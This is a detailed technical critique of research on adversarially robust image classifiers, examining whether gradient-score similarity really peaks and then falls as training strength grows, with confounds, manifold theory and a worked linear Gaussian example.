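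Averaging over ten seeds shrinks this random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The gap between the peak and the strongest setting should be compared with the error that remains. A steady decline over several settings would also be unlikely to occur by chance. The example gradients suggest that the decline is real. Srinivas and colleagues judge the gradients at the strong end to be visibly unlike the score, but if the decline were only a chance dip on a plateau, those gradients would look much like the ones at the peak.

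The spread across ten networks trained with different seeds shows how repeatable the curve is for one architecture, diffusion model and similarity metric. It covers only part of the uncertainty, because all ten networks share any bias that these choices introduce.

### Do several methods count as several tests?

Srinivas and colleagues emphasise that different methods give similar trends. At low strength, all four methods act roughly as penalties on the size of the gradient, so they are almost certain to agree. Seeing the rise with all four is therefore not much stronger evidence than seeing it with one.

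The methods differ at high strength, where similarity declines. Noise training averages over random perturbations, PGD searches for the worst one, and the gradient-norm penalty depends only on the immediate neighbourhood of the image. If similarity declines under all of them, a quirk of one method can't be the whole explanation. But all three are compared with the same reference score at σ = 0.5, so their agreement can't rule out a peak caused by holding σ fixed.

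### What the gradients look like

Srinivas and colleagues illustrate the curves by printing the gradients of networks from different parts of the sweep next to the photograph and its score. At the weak end, the gradients do not resemble the object. Around the peak, they look like the score, which is close to an outline drawing. At the strong end, the resemblance is gone again. The same sequence appears on CIFAR-10 and on the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

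These pictures are a check on LPIPS, since a person can see whether the metric's ranking is absurd. The check is informal because the researchers judged the pictures themselves, knowing how strong each network's adversarial training was, and the captions sort the networks into groups before the reader has looked at the pictures.

It would also help to know how the resemblance disappears when training is strongest. A gradient can break up into static, or it can blur into broad patches that no longer follow the object's outlines. LPIPS could give both a low similarity, even though they have different causes. In noise training, an ideal network relies on coarser features as the noise grows, so its gradient should blur. Static at high noise levels would suggest that training had gone wrong.

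Replacing every 4 × 4 block of a gradient with its average would distinguish static from broad patches. Static made of independent values would lose about 15/16 of its squared length, while broad patches would lose very little. Plotting the fraction that remains against training strength would require no new training, and would show whether the gradients from the weakest and strongest training have anything in common besides low similarity.

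### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

The second peak comes from a dataset with 1,000 classes and four times as many pixels per image as CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with PGD only, for 90 epochs, in batches of 4,096 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped after epochs 30 and 60. They increased the training strength well past the values that give the best gradients, and both similarity and accuracy declined for the most strongly trained networks. They mention ten seeds for the CIFAR-10 curves but not for these.

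The attack took three steps of size 2ε/3. If the search starts at the clean image and the gradient keeps its direction, the second step reaches the boundary, leaving one step to correct the direction. That is probably enough at a small radius, where the loss is nearly linear and the first direction is already close to the best. At a large radius, the gradient changes direction along the way, and the attack may find a perturbation that raises the loss much less than the worst one would.

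A network trained against a weak attack can learn to resist it without becoming robust, by becoming sharply nonlinear near the images, as happened to the FGSM-trained networks of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Its gradients would then be poor because training failed, even though its nominal radius was large. Srinivas and colleagues measured accuracy, sensitivity to random perturbations and similarity. Attacking their most strongly trained networks with 50 steps instead of three would show whether they are as robust as expected from their training radius.

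The reference also differs from the one on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model for this dataset takes a class as input, and the gradient is that of the logit for the class the network predicts. The appendix doesn't specify which class the diffusion model receives. If it receives the true class, the gradient and the score are for different classes whenever the network misclassifies an image, which happens more often with stronger adversarial training. For example, if a network classifies a photograph of a terrier as a sofa, a gradient that makes the image more sofa-like is compared with the score for a terrier.

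Suppose accuracy falls from 50% at the similarity peak to 20% at the strongest training. Mismatched comparisons then rise from 50% to 80% of the total, so average similarity could fall even if every gradient depicted its class as clearly as before. Restricting the comparison to images that all the networks classify correctly would remove the problem.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that wrong predictions are not the main cause of the decline in similarity. The main comparison on that dataset did not involve a predicted class, so a wrong prediction could not create a mismatch, but similarity still declined. Repeating the comparison with a class-conditional diffusion model gave qualitatively the same curves. There is no corresponding check for ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes and far more opportunity for error.

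The noise level was 1.2 on this dataset and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, noise of 1.2 is larger than the distance from mid-grey to white, so only large shapes remain visible. The score therefore contains different information on the two datasets, so the same similarity value means something different on each.

### Full-size ImageNet, where similarity only rises

For ImageNet at its usual resolution, Srinivas and colleagues used ResNet-18 models from a public collection instead of training their own. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had produced the collection for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Across these models, similarity increases with training strength, and Srinivas and colleagues report no decline.

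This result neither confirms nor contradicts the peak, because the largest training radius in the collection may be too small to show a fall. A given ℓ2 radius is a weaker attack on a larger image, so if similarity began to fall at a radius of 2 on the 64-pixel images, we would expect it to begin falling at about 7 on the 224-pixel ones. Salman and colleagues built their collection to study how well robust networks adapt to new tasks, and had no reason to include networks trained so strongly that they classify poorly.

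The comparison is rougher here because the diffusion model handles only 64 × 64 images. The team shrank each photograph before estimating its score, but the classifier's gradient has the full resolution. LPIPS needs two pictures of the same size, so either the score or the gradient has to be resized, and the choice affects the curve. Shrinking a gradient by averaging combines about 12 values into one (3.5 × 3.5), which reduces independent pixel noise by a factor of 3.5 and makes the gradients of ordinary networks look cleaner than they are. Enlarging the score instead gives a blurred reference, which no sharp gradient can match exactly. The direction of the trend is probably the same either way, but its size may differ, and the similarity values should not be compared with those for the 64 × 64 networks.

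### Digits with a letter attached

The fourth dataset tests a different part of the theory. Srinivas and colleagues made images of 56 × 28 pixels, each with a handwritten MNIST digit in one half and the letter "A" in the other, and randomly chose which went on top. The network has to name the digit, so the letter is a distractor, a part of the image that carries no information about the class.

They trained two ResNet-18s for nine epochs each, one normally and one adversarially. The attack used in adversarial training took ten steps, each a quarter of the radius, which allows more correction than the three steps used on ImageNet. They then added noise to the digit alone or to the letter alone and measured how much the outputs changed. The normally trained network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger in the adversarially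 trained network, which also had perceptually aligned gradients.

The experiment has only two networks, so it isn't a sweep, and the robust one can't be placed on a scale of training strength because its radius was chosen at random from 1, 4 and 8. With pixel values between 0 and 1, these radii allow average changes of about 6, 26 and 51 brightness steps out of 255, ranging from barely visible noise to heavy corruption. The experiment supports the claim that robust training makes a network ignore irrelevant parts of an image, but it doesn't test whether stronger training eventually makes the network ignore relevant parts too.

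A sweep on these images would be valuable because the correct answer is known at every pixel. A good gradient is blank over the letter. One could plot the fraction of the gradient's squared length that falls on the digit against the radius, without a diffusion model or LPIPS. If that fraction rose and then fell, the decline would not depend on any reference score. If it kept rising while the gradient's resemblance to the score declined, the two would measure different properties.

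The distractor letter would need to vary from image to image for a fair comparison with gradient-score similarity. A good denoiser can restore a letter that always looks the same almost perfectly, so the score over it is close to zero at moderate noise. That reason doesn't apply to the backgrounds of photographs, which do vary.

### Where the peak has appeared

| Images | Training | Networks | Course of similarity as strength increases |
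|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient-norm penalty, smoothness penalty, noise, PGD | ResNet-18, ten seeds | Rises, peaks, falls |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | PGD | ResNet-18 | Rises, peaks, falls |
| ImageNet, full size | PGD | ResNet-18, pretrained | Rises |
| Digits with a letter | PGD | ResNet-18, one ordinary and one robust | Not measured |

The evidence for the peak in gradient-score similarity therefore comes from two datasets. They differ considerably in number of classes and variety of images, which strengthens the evidence. But both consist of small images, and the same team trained and measured all the networks.

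### A smaller learning rate for stronger penalties

Changes in the learning rate could have caused part of the decline on CIFAR-10. When the gradient-norm or smoothness penalty had a large weight, λ, Srinivas and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to the increase in λ. This is reasonable because a large λ makes the penalty contribute more to each update, and the network's weights can overshoot and diverge unless the learning rate is lowered.

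The side effect is on the classification loss. Write η for the learning rate, ℓ for the classification loss and R for the penalty. Each update changes the weights by

−η(∇ℓ + λ∇R)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. With λ ten times larger and η ten times smaller, the contribution of the penalty stays the same, but the contribution of the classification loss is a tenth of what it was. The network gets a tenth as much practice at telling the classes apart in the same number of epochs.

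The schedule allows a rough estimate of this. At the normal learning rate, 150 epochs at the full rate, 25 at a tenth of it and 25 at a hundredth are equivalent to about 153 full-rate epochs. Reducing the learning rate tenfold leaves the equivalent of about 15, and reducing it a hundredfold leaves about 1.5. These figures are imprecise because progress in training isn't proportional to the summed size of the updates. Still, a network with so little effective training on the classes could have low accuracy and uninformative gradients for that reason alone.

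If training runs long enough to converge, the learning rate matters much less. One test is to train strongly penalised networks for proportionally more epochs and see whether their accuracy and similarity recover. Another, which takes less compute, is to check whether their loss on the training images was still falling when training ended.

The training description mentions this learning-rate adjustment only for the two penalties. Noise training and PGD used the standard schedule, so a decline under those methods must have another cause. The adjustment makes the position and steepness of the fall in the penalty sweeps less reliable, but it cannot explain the fall on 64 × 64 ImageNet.

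### One architecture throughout

Every network in these experiments is a ResNet-18, an architecture that normally uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradient-norm penalties work poorly with these units.

This happens because a ReLU unit's slope is constant while the unit stays on or off. When training computes how to reduce the penalty, it treats each unit's state as fixed, so it does not account for small changes to the image that would switch some units and give the network a very different slope. The penalty can therefore lower the slope at the training images, and considerably reduce accuracy, without making the network flat around those images.

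The steep loss of accuracy in the gradient-norm sweep might therefore begin later in a network with smooth units, and the peak in similarity might move with it. The smoothness penalty is a partial control within the existing experiments, because it evaluates the network at x + n, where some units have switched, and so includes the effect of switching. If both penalties peak at networks of similar accuracy, the ReLU problem is probably minor. If the gradient-norm penalty loses accuracy much sooner, its curve reflects the use of ReLUs more than it reflects robustness.

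ResNet-18 is also a small network by current standards. A larger one may fit attacked images at radii where ResNet-18 no longer can, and the decline would then start at a larger radius. A sweep with two sizes of the same architecture would test this. Srinivas and colleagues varied the training method and the dataset but kept the network fixed, so their results do not show whether the peak's radius depends on the network.

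### The absence of a replication

Srinivas and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2023 and revised it in March 2024. Between those dates, they presented it at two of the field's main conferences, as a talk at an ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning and as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS. Even so, no other group appears to have repeated the sweep with gradient-score similarity.

A replication could be modest, because the team's code and the diffusion models are public and training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes little compute. Without any retraining, researchers could compare the gradients of one set of networks with scores at many noise levels, under several similarity metrics. Srinivas and colleagues used one metric throughout and one value of σ per dataset. Changing those two choices would show whether the peak on CIFAR-10 comes from the networks or from how similarity was measured.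 The 64 × 64 ImageNet networks take more compute to reproduce, but they matter more because similarity declined in them under adversarial training without any adjustment of the learning rate.

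## The claim that the fall marks excessive robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain the rise and fall of gradient-score similarity by comparing how sensitive a network is to changes along the data manifold and away from it. They divide each sweep into three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, slowly falling | Steady | High | Unlike the score |
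| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Steady | High | Like the score |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Unlike the score |

They set no numerical thresholds between the regimes. Their case for the word "excessive" has four steps:

1. A network can give up off-manifold sensitivity without raising its training loss, so this sensitivity falls first.
2. Stronger training then lowers on-manifold sensitivity, and accuracy falls with it.
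3. The gradients stop resembling the score.
4. The network has therefore become more robust than it should be.

### Off-manifold robustness and gradient direction

Write g for the input gradient of one output f at an image x, and split it into a part g_on inside the tangent space and a part g_off orthogonal to it. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and u_off its off-manifold part. A network has relative off-manifold robustness at level ρ if

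E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

It has on-manifold gradient alignment at level ρ if

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ

The left side of the second formula is the off-manifold share. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two conditions coincide as σ goes to zero. For small noise, f changes by about g · u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖², as it was for the smoothness penalty. For off-manifold noise, the change is about g · u_off, which equals g_off · u because perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero. Its average square is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the off-manifold share. If g = (3, 4) and only the first pixel is a tangent direction, both ratios are 16/25, or 64%.

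The theorem equates two descriptions of the same property, so it does not explain why robust training produces that property. It also doesn't guarantee that the off-manifold share of the gradient is small. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites this account for the view that off-manifold robustness forces gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space, but the approximation can be loose. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder to generate digits on a known 10-dimensional manifold among 1,024 pixel values. They measured the length of the gradient's on-manifold part relative to the whole gradient, ‖g_on‖/‖g‖. This ratio is about 0.1 for a random direction, and it averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so roughly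 half of the robust gradient's squared length was still off the manifold.

### Why off-manifold sensitivity should fall first

A gradient-norm penalty separates into λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖², where g_on and g_off are the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient. Suppose all images lie exactly on a flat sheet, and we change a network so that it first projects its input onto that sheet. Its outputs for real images stay the same, and so does its classification loss, but its off-manifold gradient becomes zero, which removes the second term of the penalty.

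It can't remove the first term as easily. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph lie a distance D apart on the sheet, and the probability of "cat" drops from 0.95 to 0.05 between them, the average slope is 0.9/D. A flatter network would have to bring the two outputs closer together, which raises the loss.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses off-manifold gradients for data on a flat subspace. Training never changes the part of the first-layer weights that is perpendicular to the subspace, because every training image is zero in those directions. This part keeps its random initial values, which produce a large off-manifold gradient. A penalty on the squared weights multiplies this part by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty's weight. With ηλ = 0.00005,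 this part shrinks to 37% of its initial size in 20,000 steps.

An experiment on digits reduced to 32 dimensions instead used smaller initial first-layer weights. Attacks orthogonal to the data subspace needed larger perturbations than before, while attacks within it needed about the same.

For linear models, Srinivas and colleagues point out that weight decay keeps the weights, which are also the input gradient, within the span of the training images. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) connects this to adversarial training, which under some conditions is equivalent to ridge regression (a penalty on squared weights) or the Lasso (a penalty on absolute weights).

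The choice between these penalties can affect whether the preferred weights lie on the sheet. Suppose all images are multiples of (1, 2) and the model must return 1 for (1, 2). The weights (0.2, 0.4) lie on the sheet, and their absolute values sum to 0.6. The weights (0, 0.5) fit equally well with a sum of 0.5, although a fifth of their squared length is off the sheet. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary, which penalises the sum of absolute values, therefore favours some off-manifold sensitivity here. The argument is safer for the ℓ2 adversary that Srinivas and colleagues used.

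If removing off-manifold sensitivity involved no trade-off, a fully trained network would have none at any positive λ. In the sweeps, this sensitivity falls gradually as λ increases. One possible reason is that training stops too early, since the shrinkage that Melamed and colleagues derive takes many steps and is slower for small λ.

The other possibility is that some off-manifold sensitivity is useful. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length, which varies a lot, separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak, which varies little, distinguishes the hummingbird from those insects. Haldar and colleagues count low-variance features such as the beak as off-manifold, and a classifier that ignored them would make more errors.

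The same could happen with CIFAR-10. According to Melamed and colleagues, 98 linear directions capture 90% of the variance of its images and 216 capture 95%, so a flat space of 128 dimensions would miss between 5% and 10%. The autoencoder's manifold is curved and may miss a different amount, but any detail it misses counts as off-manifold even if it helps classification. Longer training at a fixed strength would help distinguish the two explanations. Off-manifold sensitivity would keep falling without raising the classification loss if it were useless, and would level off if classification depended on it.

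### The sensitivity curves

To measure sensitivity on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues projected random noise either onto the tangent space or orthogonal to it, then perturbed each image by a fixed distance in the resulting direction. They recorded the Euclidean distance between the network's outputs before and after the perturbation.

At the weakest training strengths, the classifier's outputs are more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As training gets stronger, off-manifold sensitivity falls steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stays roughly constant. Eventually on-manifold sensitivity falls too, together with accuracy. The same sequence occurs with the gradient-norm penalty, noise training and PGD over ten seeds.

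This is good evidence for the order of events in the first two steps of the argument. Srinivas and colleagues also predicted that the training loss would rise as on-manifold sensitivity fell, but they report accuracy, not training loss. The loss would show a problem earlier, because a network can become less confident long before it starts choosing the wrong class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that robust networks are 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks.

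Confidence also affects how to read the flat part of the on-manifold curve. Srinivas and colleagues define the network's output as a list of probabilities, though they differentiate the logits. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.048 at p = 0.95 and 0.228 at p = 0.65. If the curves show probabilities, on-manifold sensitivity could stay constant while the sensitivity of the logits fell nearly fivefold.

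The point where the two curves cross is also easy to misread. The tangent space has 128 dimensions and the space orthogonal to it has 2,944. For a perturbation of length r that is random within one of these spaces, the average squared change in a nearly linear output is

r²‖g_on‖²/128 on the manifold, and r²‖g_off‖²/2,944 off it.

If on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity are equal, ‖g_off‖² is 23 times ‖g_on‖², and the off-manifold share is 23/24, or about 96%. A random direction would have the same expected share, so the gradient of a network that has just entered the Bayes-aligned regime is no better aligned with the manifold than chance. For the share to fall to 50%, on-manifold sensitivity would have to be √23, or about 4.8, times off-manifold sensitivity.

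By the same calculation, the gradients of the networks with the weakest adversarial training are less aligned than chance. Bordt and colleagues found ordinary gradients better aligned than chance on every dataset they tried, including CIFAR-10. However, they trained on images reconstructed by an autoencoder, which removes most off-manifold detail. The difference may mean that ordinary networks use such detail when it is available, which would fit the explanation that off-manifold sensitivity is partly useful.

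### From lower sensitivity to lower similarity

Lower on-manifold sensitivity makes a gradient look less like the score only if off-manifold sensitivity falls by a smaller proportion, because the off-manifold share depends on the ratio of the two. If both halve, the gradient halves in length but keeps its direction, so it looks the same after rescaling for display.

The table uses invented sensitivities and the dimensions of the CIFAR-10 tangent space to show what can happen at the strong end of a sweep.

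| Point in the sweep | On-manifold sensitivity | Off-manifold sensitivity | Off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest training | 1.00 | 1.50 | 98% |
| Curves cross | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96% |
| Peak similarity | 1.00 | 0.20 | 48% |
| Strongest training, both fall equally | 0.25 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Strongest training, on-manifold falls faster | 0.10 | 0.05 | 85% |

Both sensitivities are lower in either version of the strongest training than at the peak, and their curves do not cross again. But the gradient keeps its alignment in one version and loses most of it in the other. A reader could hardly tell the two versions apart on a plot where both curves end near zero.

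If the ratio stays the same, a loss of similarity has to come from a change of direction within the tangent space or from a new pattern in the off-manifold part, which the theory treats as noise. The tangent space contains many directions that have nothing to do with the class. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with random tangent directions, which look structured but do not highlight what matters for the classification. They conclude that lying in the tangent space is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The gradient of a strongly trained network could stay in the tangent space and still turn away from the score, for example if the network relies on overall brightness instead of outlines.

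The published curves do not show which of these happens. Srinivas and colleagues report that both sensitivities fall at the strong end, but they give no ratio between them. The theorem also links sensitivity and direction only when both are measured for the same function, whereas their main similarity comparison on CIFAR-10 uses the sum of all ten logit gradients and their sensitivity curves measure the change in the whole list of outputs.

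Computing ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖² for the gradients used in the similarity comparison would answer the question. If this share rises as similarity falls, the gradient is leaving the manifold again. If it stays constant, the gradient is either turning within the tangent space or changing its off-manifold pattern, and comparing the similarity score with the score for g_on alone would show which. The theorem does not predict the fall in either case.

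### The signal manifold

Srinivas and colleagues distinguish between directions within the data manifold. They call the part of an image that identifies the class, such as the bird in a photograph, the signal. The rest is the distractor, such as the background of the photograph or the letter "A" in their digit images. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the remaining pixels statistically independent of the class. The signal manifold consists of the variations in the signal pixels.

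The idea builds on work by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, who tested in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* whether large input gradients mark the features that matter for the task. Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, and that robust networks are insensitive to changes off that manifold. They also give a proof that the Bayes classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, because the distractor contributes equally to every class score and so cancels.

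The proof requires a stronger condition than the definition provides. Consider images of two pixels, each close to −1 or 1, where the pixels have the same sign in class A and opposite signs in class B. Neither pixel alone is informative about the class, so a mask that removes the first pixel satisfies the definition, and the second pixel counts as a distractor. But once the first pixel is known, the second determines the class, so the Bayes classifier has a nonzero gradient at the second pixel. The cancellation holds if the distractor is independent of the class *given the signal*, as with a background unrelated to the object.

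Some datasets have no useful distractor. Srinivas and colleagues mention plain handwritten digits, where the background is empty, and datasets with many diverse classes, where the background helps identify the class. If the whole image is signal, even the Bayes classifier's gradient may highlight all of it.

The distinction also makes the sensitivity curves harder to interpret. The autoencoder estimates the tangent space of the data manifold, not of the signal manifold, so on-manifold sensitivity includes sensitivity to the background. If a network stopped responding to backgrounds, its on-manifold sensitivity would fall while its gradient would improve. Accuracy falls at the same time, which suggests that strong training also reduces sensitivity to the signal, but the on-manifold curve can't show how much of the drop comes from the background and how much from the signal.

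### Other causes of the fall

A network that returns the same output for every image has no sensitivity on or off the manifold and chance-level accuracy. A network approaching this state would produce the falling curves that define excessive robustness. So the curves alone are not enough to distinguish a well-trained network that has become too robust from one whose training has failed.

Constant output can even be the optimal solution to the training problem. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a linear classifier, setting all weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss when the perturbation radius is large enough. Beyond that radius, the adversary's perturbations raise the loss of any linear classifier by at least as much as classifying images correctly lowers it.

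The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues observed something similar when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At large radii, the weights hardly moved from their random starting values during the first 2,000 updates, and the training error fell slowly. In small networks, every ReLU unit in a layer can also end up outputting zero for all training images, so the network's output no longer depends on the image.

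On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Shaeiri and colleagues found that training from random weights failed above a radius of about 0.35. With a warm start from a network already trained at 0.3, training at 0.4 gave 98% accuracy on clean digits and 90% under attack. On a few attacked digits, this network's gradients looked more compact and more concentrated on the digit than those of the network trained at 0.3. This suggests that gradients need not deteriorate at a radius where training from scratch fails.

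The same team then trained a network at 0.5, where an adversary can turn any digit into uniform grey and no classifier should beat guessing. The network seemed to reach 80% accuracy, but only because the usual attack was too weak. Its accuracy dropped to 30% when the attack took more, smaller steps, and below 20% under another variant.

A network's output can also be flat around each image, so that the gradient vanishes there, but still vary between images. A gradient-norm penalty permits this because it acts only at the training images. The network would remain accurate, and a larger perturbation could still change its output. This explanation fits the sweeps poorly, since both accuracy and sensitivity to perturbations of fixed size fall.

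These causes make different predictions for measurements that the sweeps do not report.

| Cause | Training loss | Length of the logit gradient | Gradient after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful training that suppresses useful features | Adversarial loss near its minimum, clean loss raised | Short, clearly above zero | Structured but unlike the score |
| Failed optimisation | Adversarial loss higher than after a gradual increase in strength | Varies | Close to static if the weights stay near their random start |
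| Nearly constant output | Close to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for ten equally common classes | Near zero | Blank if exactly zero, otherwise unreliable |
| Gradient vanishes only near the images | Can be low on clean images | Near zero, though outputs differ between images | Blank or fragmented |

Bordt and colleagues found that gradients at the start of training are no better aligned with the manifold than random directions are. The entry for static is based on this finding, because a network stuck near its initial weights should have similar gradients.

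Rescaling every gradient to the same length prevents a loss of contrast from lowering the similarity, unless the gradient is so close to zero that rounding errors determine its direction.

Failed optimisation is the easiest cause to test, by increasing the radius gradually during training and checking whether the adversarial loss ends lower and the gradients recover. Liu and colleagues tried such a schedule on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. It reduced the clean error of VGG, another convolutional network, from 28.3% to 23.6%, but that of ResNet-18 only from 18.62% to 18.55%. ResNet-18 therefore trains about as well without the schedule at this moderate radius, and any serious optimisation failure in that architecture would have to begin at larger radii, where the similarity curves fall.

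One can detect nearly constant outputs by dividing each sensitivity by the typical distance between the network's outputs for images of different classes. This ratio falls if strong training removes sensitivity to features within each image while keeping the classes apart, but it stays the same if training only compresses all outputs by the same factor.

Srinivas and colleagues find the same joint fall with noise training, which has no adversary, so the fall in that case can't come from an adversary that is too weak or that makes the loss harder to minimise. But noise hides most of what distinguishes the classes, so the ideal classifier for very noisy images also returns nearly the same probabilities for every image. Low sensitivity and low clean accuracy would then be the right solution for the noise level used in training.

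### The standard behind "excessive"

Calling a network too robust requires a standard for how robust it should be. Srinivas and colleagues suggest, as a guiding principle, not exceeding the robustness of the Bayes classifier. They do not measure that classifier's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and nobody knows its output for photographs. In practice, the drop in accuracy has to serve as the evidence that a network is more robust than the Bayes classifier. The drop shows that the network classifies clean images less accurately, but adversarial training does not minimise the error on clean images.

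The paper acknowledges that it uses the score in place of the Bayes gradient and does not rigorously explain why robust training produces off-manifold robustness. It suggests that simplifying assumptions about the model could turn its argument about the penalty into a proof, but cautions that the argument may not be exact when the signal manifold differs from the data manifold. Such a proof would account for the early fall in off-manifold sensitivity, but it would not establish that a later fall in on-manifold sensitivity must turn the gradient away from the score.

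## A linear classifier for which the whole curve can be computed

For simple artificial data, unlike for photographs, the Bayes classifier has a known exact formula, and so does the most robust classifier at each radius. One can therefore work out a whole sweep on paper, without a diffusion model, LPIPS or any training that might fail. The example below uses numbers invented for illustration.

### The best direction at each radius

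Suppose two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier assigns an image x to the first class if w · x is positive. Its input gradient is w at every image, so we only need to track one vector as the training strength varies. The Bayes classifier has w = Σ⁻¹μ.

An ℓ2 adversary of radius ε can move w · x towards the wrong side by ε‖w‖. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore

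Φ( (w · μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below t. Multiplying w by a positive number leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged, so only the direction of w matters. Setting the derivative to zero gives

μ − εw/‖w‖ = cΣw

for some positive number c. We can choose the length of w so that c = 1. Writing κ for ε/‖w‖ and rearranging, we get

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, with ε = κ‖w‖

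One can trace the sweep by choosing a range of κ values and computing w, then the radius, for each. If the axes vary independently with variances λᵢ, each weight wᵢ is μᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

Kumano (2026) gives the same formula in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* and credits closely related versions to two earlier papers. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved that no classifier, linear or not, does better under attack on these data. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) write the solution as w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is a shift of length ε. This is the Bayes classifier for two classes that the adversary has already pushed towards each other. In the notation used here z = κw, so the adversary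 cancels a fraction κ/(λᵢ + κ) of the class difference along axis i, and this fraction is largest along the axes with the least variance.

The optimal w has the same direction when training minimises a smooth loss, as it does in practice, instead of the number of errors. For a decreasing convex loss such as the logistic loss, setting the derivative to zero again makes μ − εw/‖w‖ a positive multiple of Σw, and only one direction of w satisfies this.

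Other kinds of robust training pass through the same directions. Ridge regression, which fits labels of ±1 by least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖², gives (Σ + μμᵀ + λI)⁻¹μ. The term μμᵀ changes only the length of this vector, so its direction is the one for κ = λ. For a linear classifier, the gradient-norm penalty is the same as ridge regression, and the smoothness penalty differs only in the scale of λ. Training with noise of standard deviation s adds s² to every variance, which gives κ = s². On these data, all four methods that Srinivas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would therefore pass through the same directions, at both weak and strong settings, so their agreement would count as one result.

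### A sweep in numbers

Let the images have three independent axes with variances 1, 0.05 and 0.0001, and let the true mean be μ = (1, 0.5, 0). The first axis is a coarse feature, with a large difference between the classes and a large spread. The second is a finer feature whose class difference is half as large, but it separates the classes better because its spread is much smaller. The third axis is off the manifold. Images hardly vary along it, and the classes do not differ there.

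A training algorithm has to estimate the mean from data. With 100 images, the estimate along the third axis is typically off by 0.01/√100 = 0.001, so let the estimated mean be (1, 0.5, 0.001). The other two estimates would also be off, by about 0.1 and 0.02, but this example uses the exact values to isolate the off-manifold error. It also treats the covariance as known, whereas Dan and colleagues estimate both the mean and the covariance.

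The classifiers in the table use the estimated mean, and the accuracies use the true one.

| κ | Radius ε | Weights w | Off-manifold share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 10, 10) | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | (1.00, 9.80, 0.91) | 0.8% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | (0.99, 8.33, 0.10) | 0.01% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | (0.91, 3.33, 0.01) | below 0.001% | 98.6% | 88.0% |
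| 1 | 0.690 | (0.50, 0.48, 0.001) | below 0.001% | 92.6% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 1.036 | (0.09, 0.05, 0.0001) | below 0.001% | 89.7% | 53.6% |
| ∞ | 1.118 | direction (1, 0.5, 0.001) | below 0.001% | 89.3% | 50.0% |

In the top row, half of the squared gradient comes from an error of 0.001 in one estimate. Dividing this error by a variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of 10, as large as the weight on the best feature. This weight barely reduces clean accuracy because clean images vary little along that axis. But an adversary can exploit it fully, so adversarial training with even a tiny radius removes most of it.

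Srinivas and colleagues argue that a robust linear model gives zero weight to any coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label. The top row shows that an ordinary model can give such a coordinate nonzero weight because a small sample contains accidental correlations. This can also happen with unlimited data. Suppose the first pixel is the label plus some noise and the second pixel is the same noise alone. The second pixel is uncorrelated with the label, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1).

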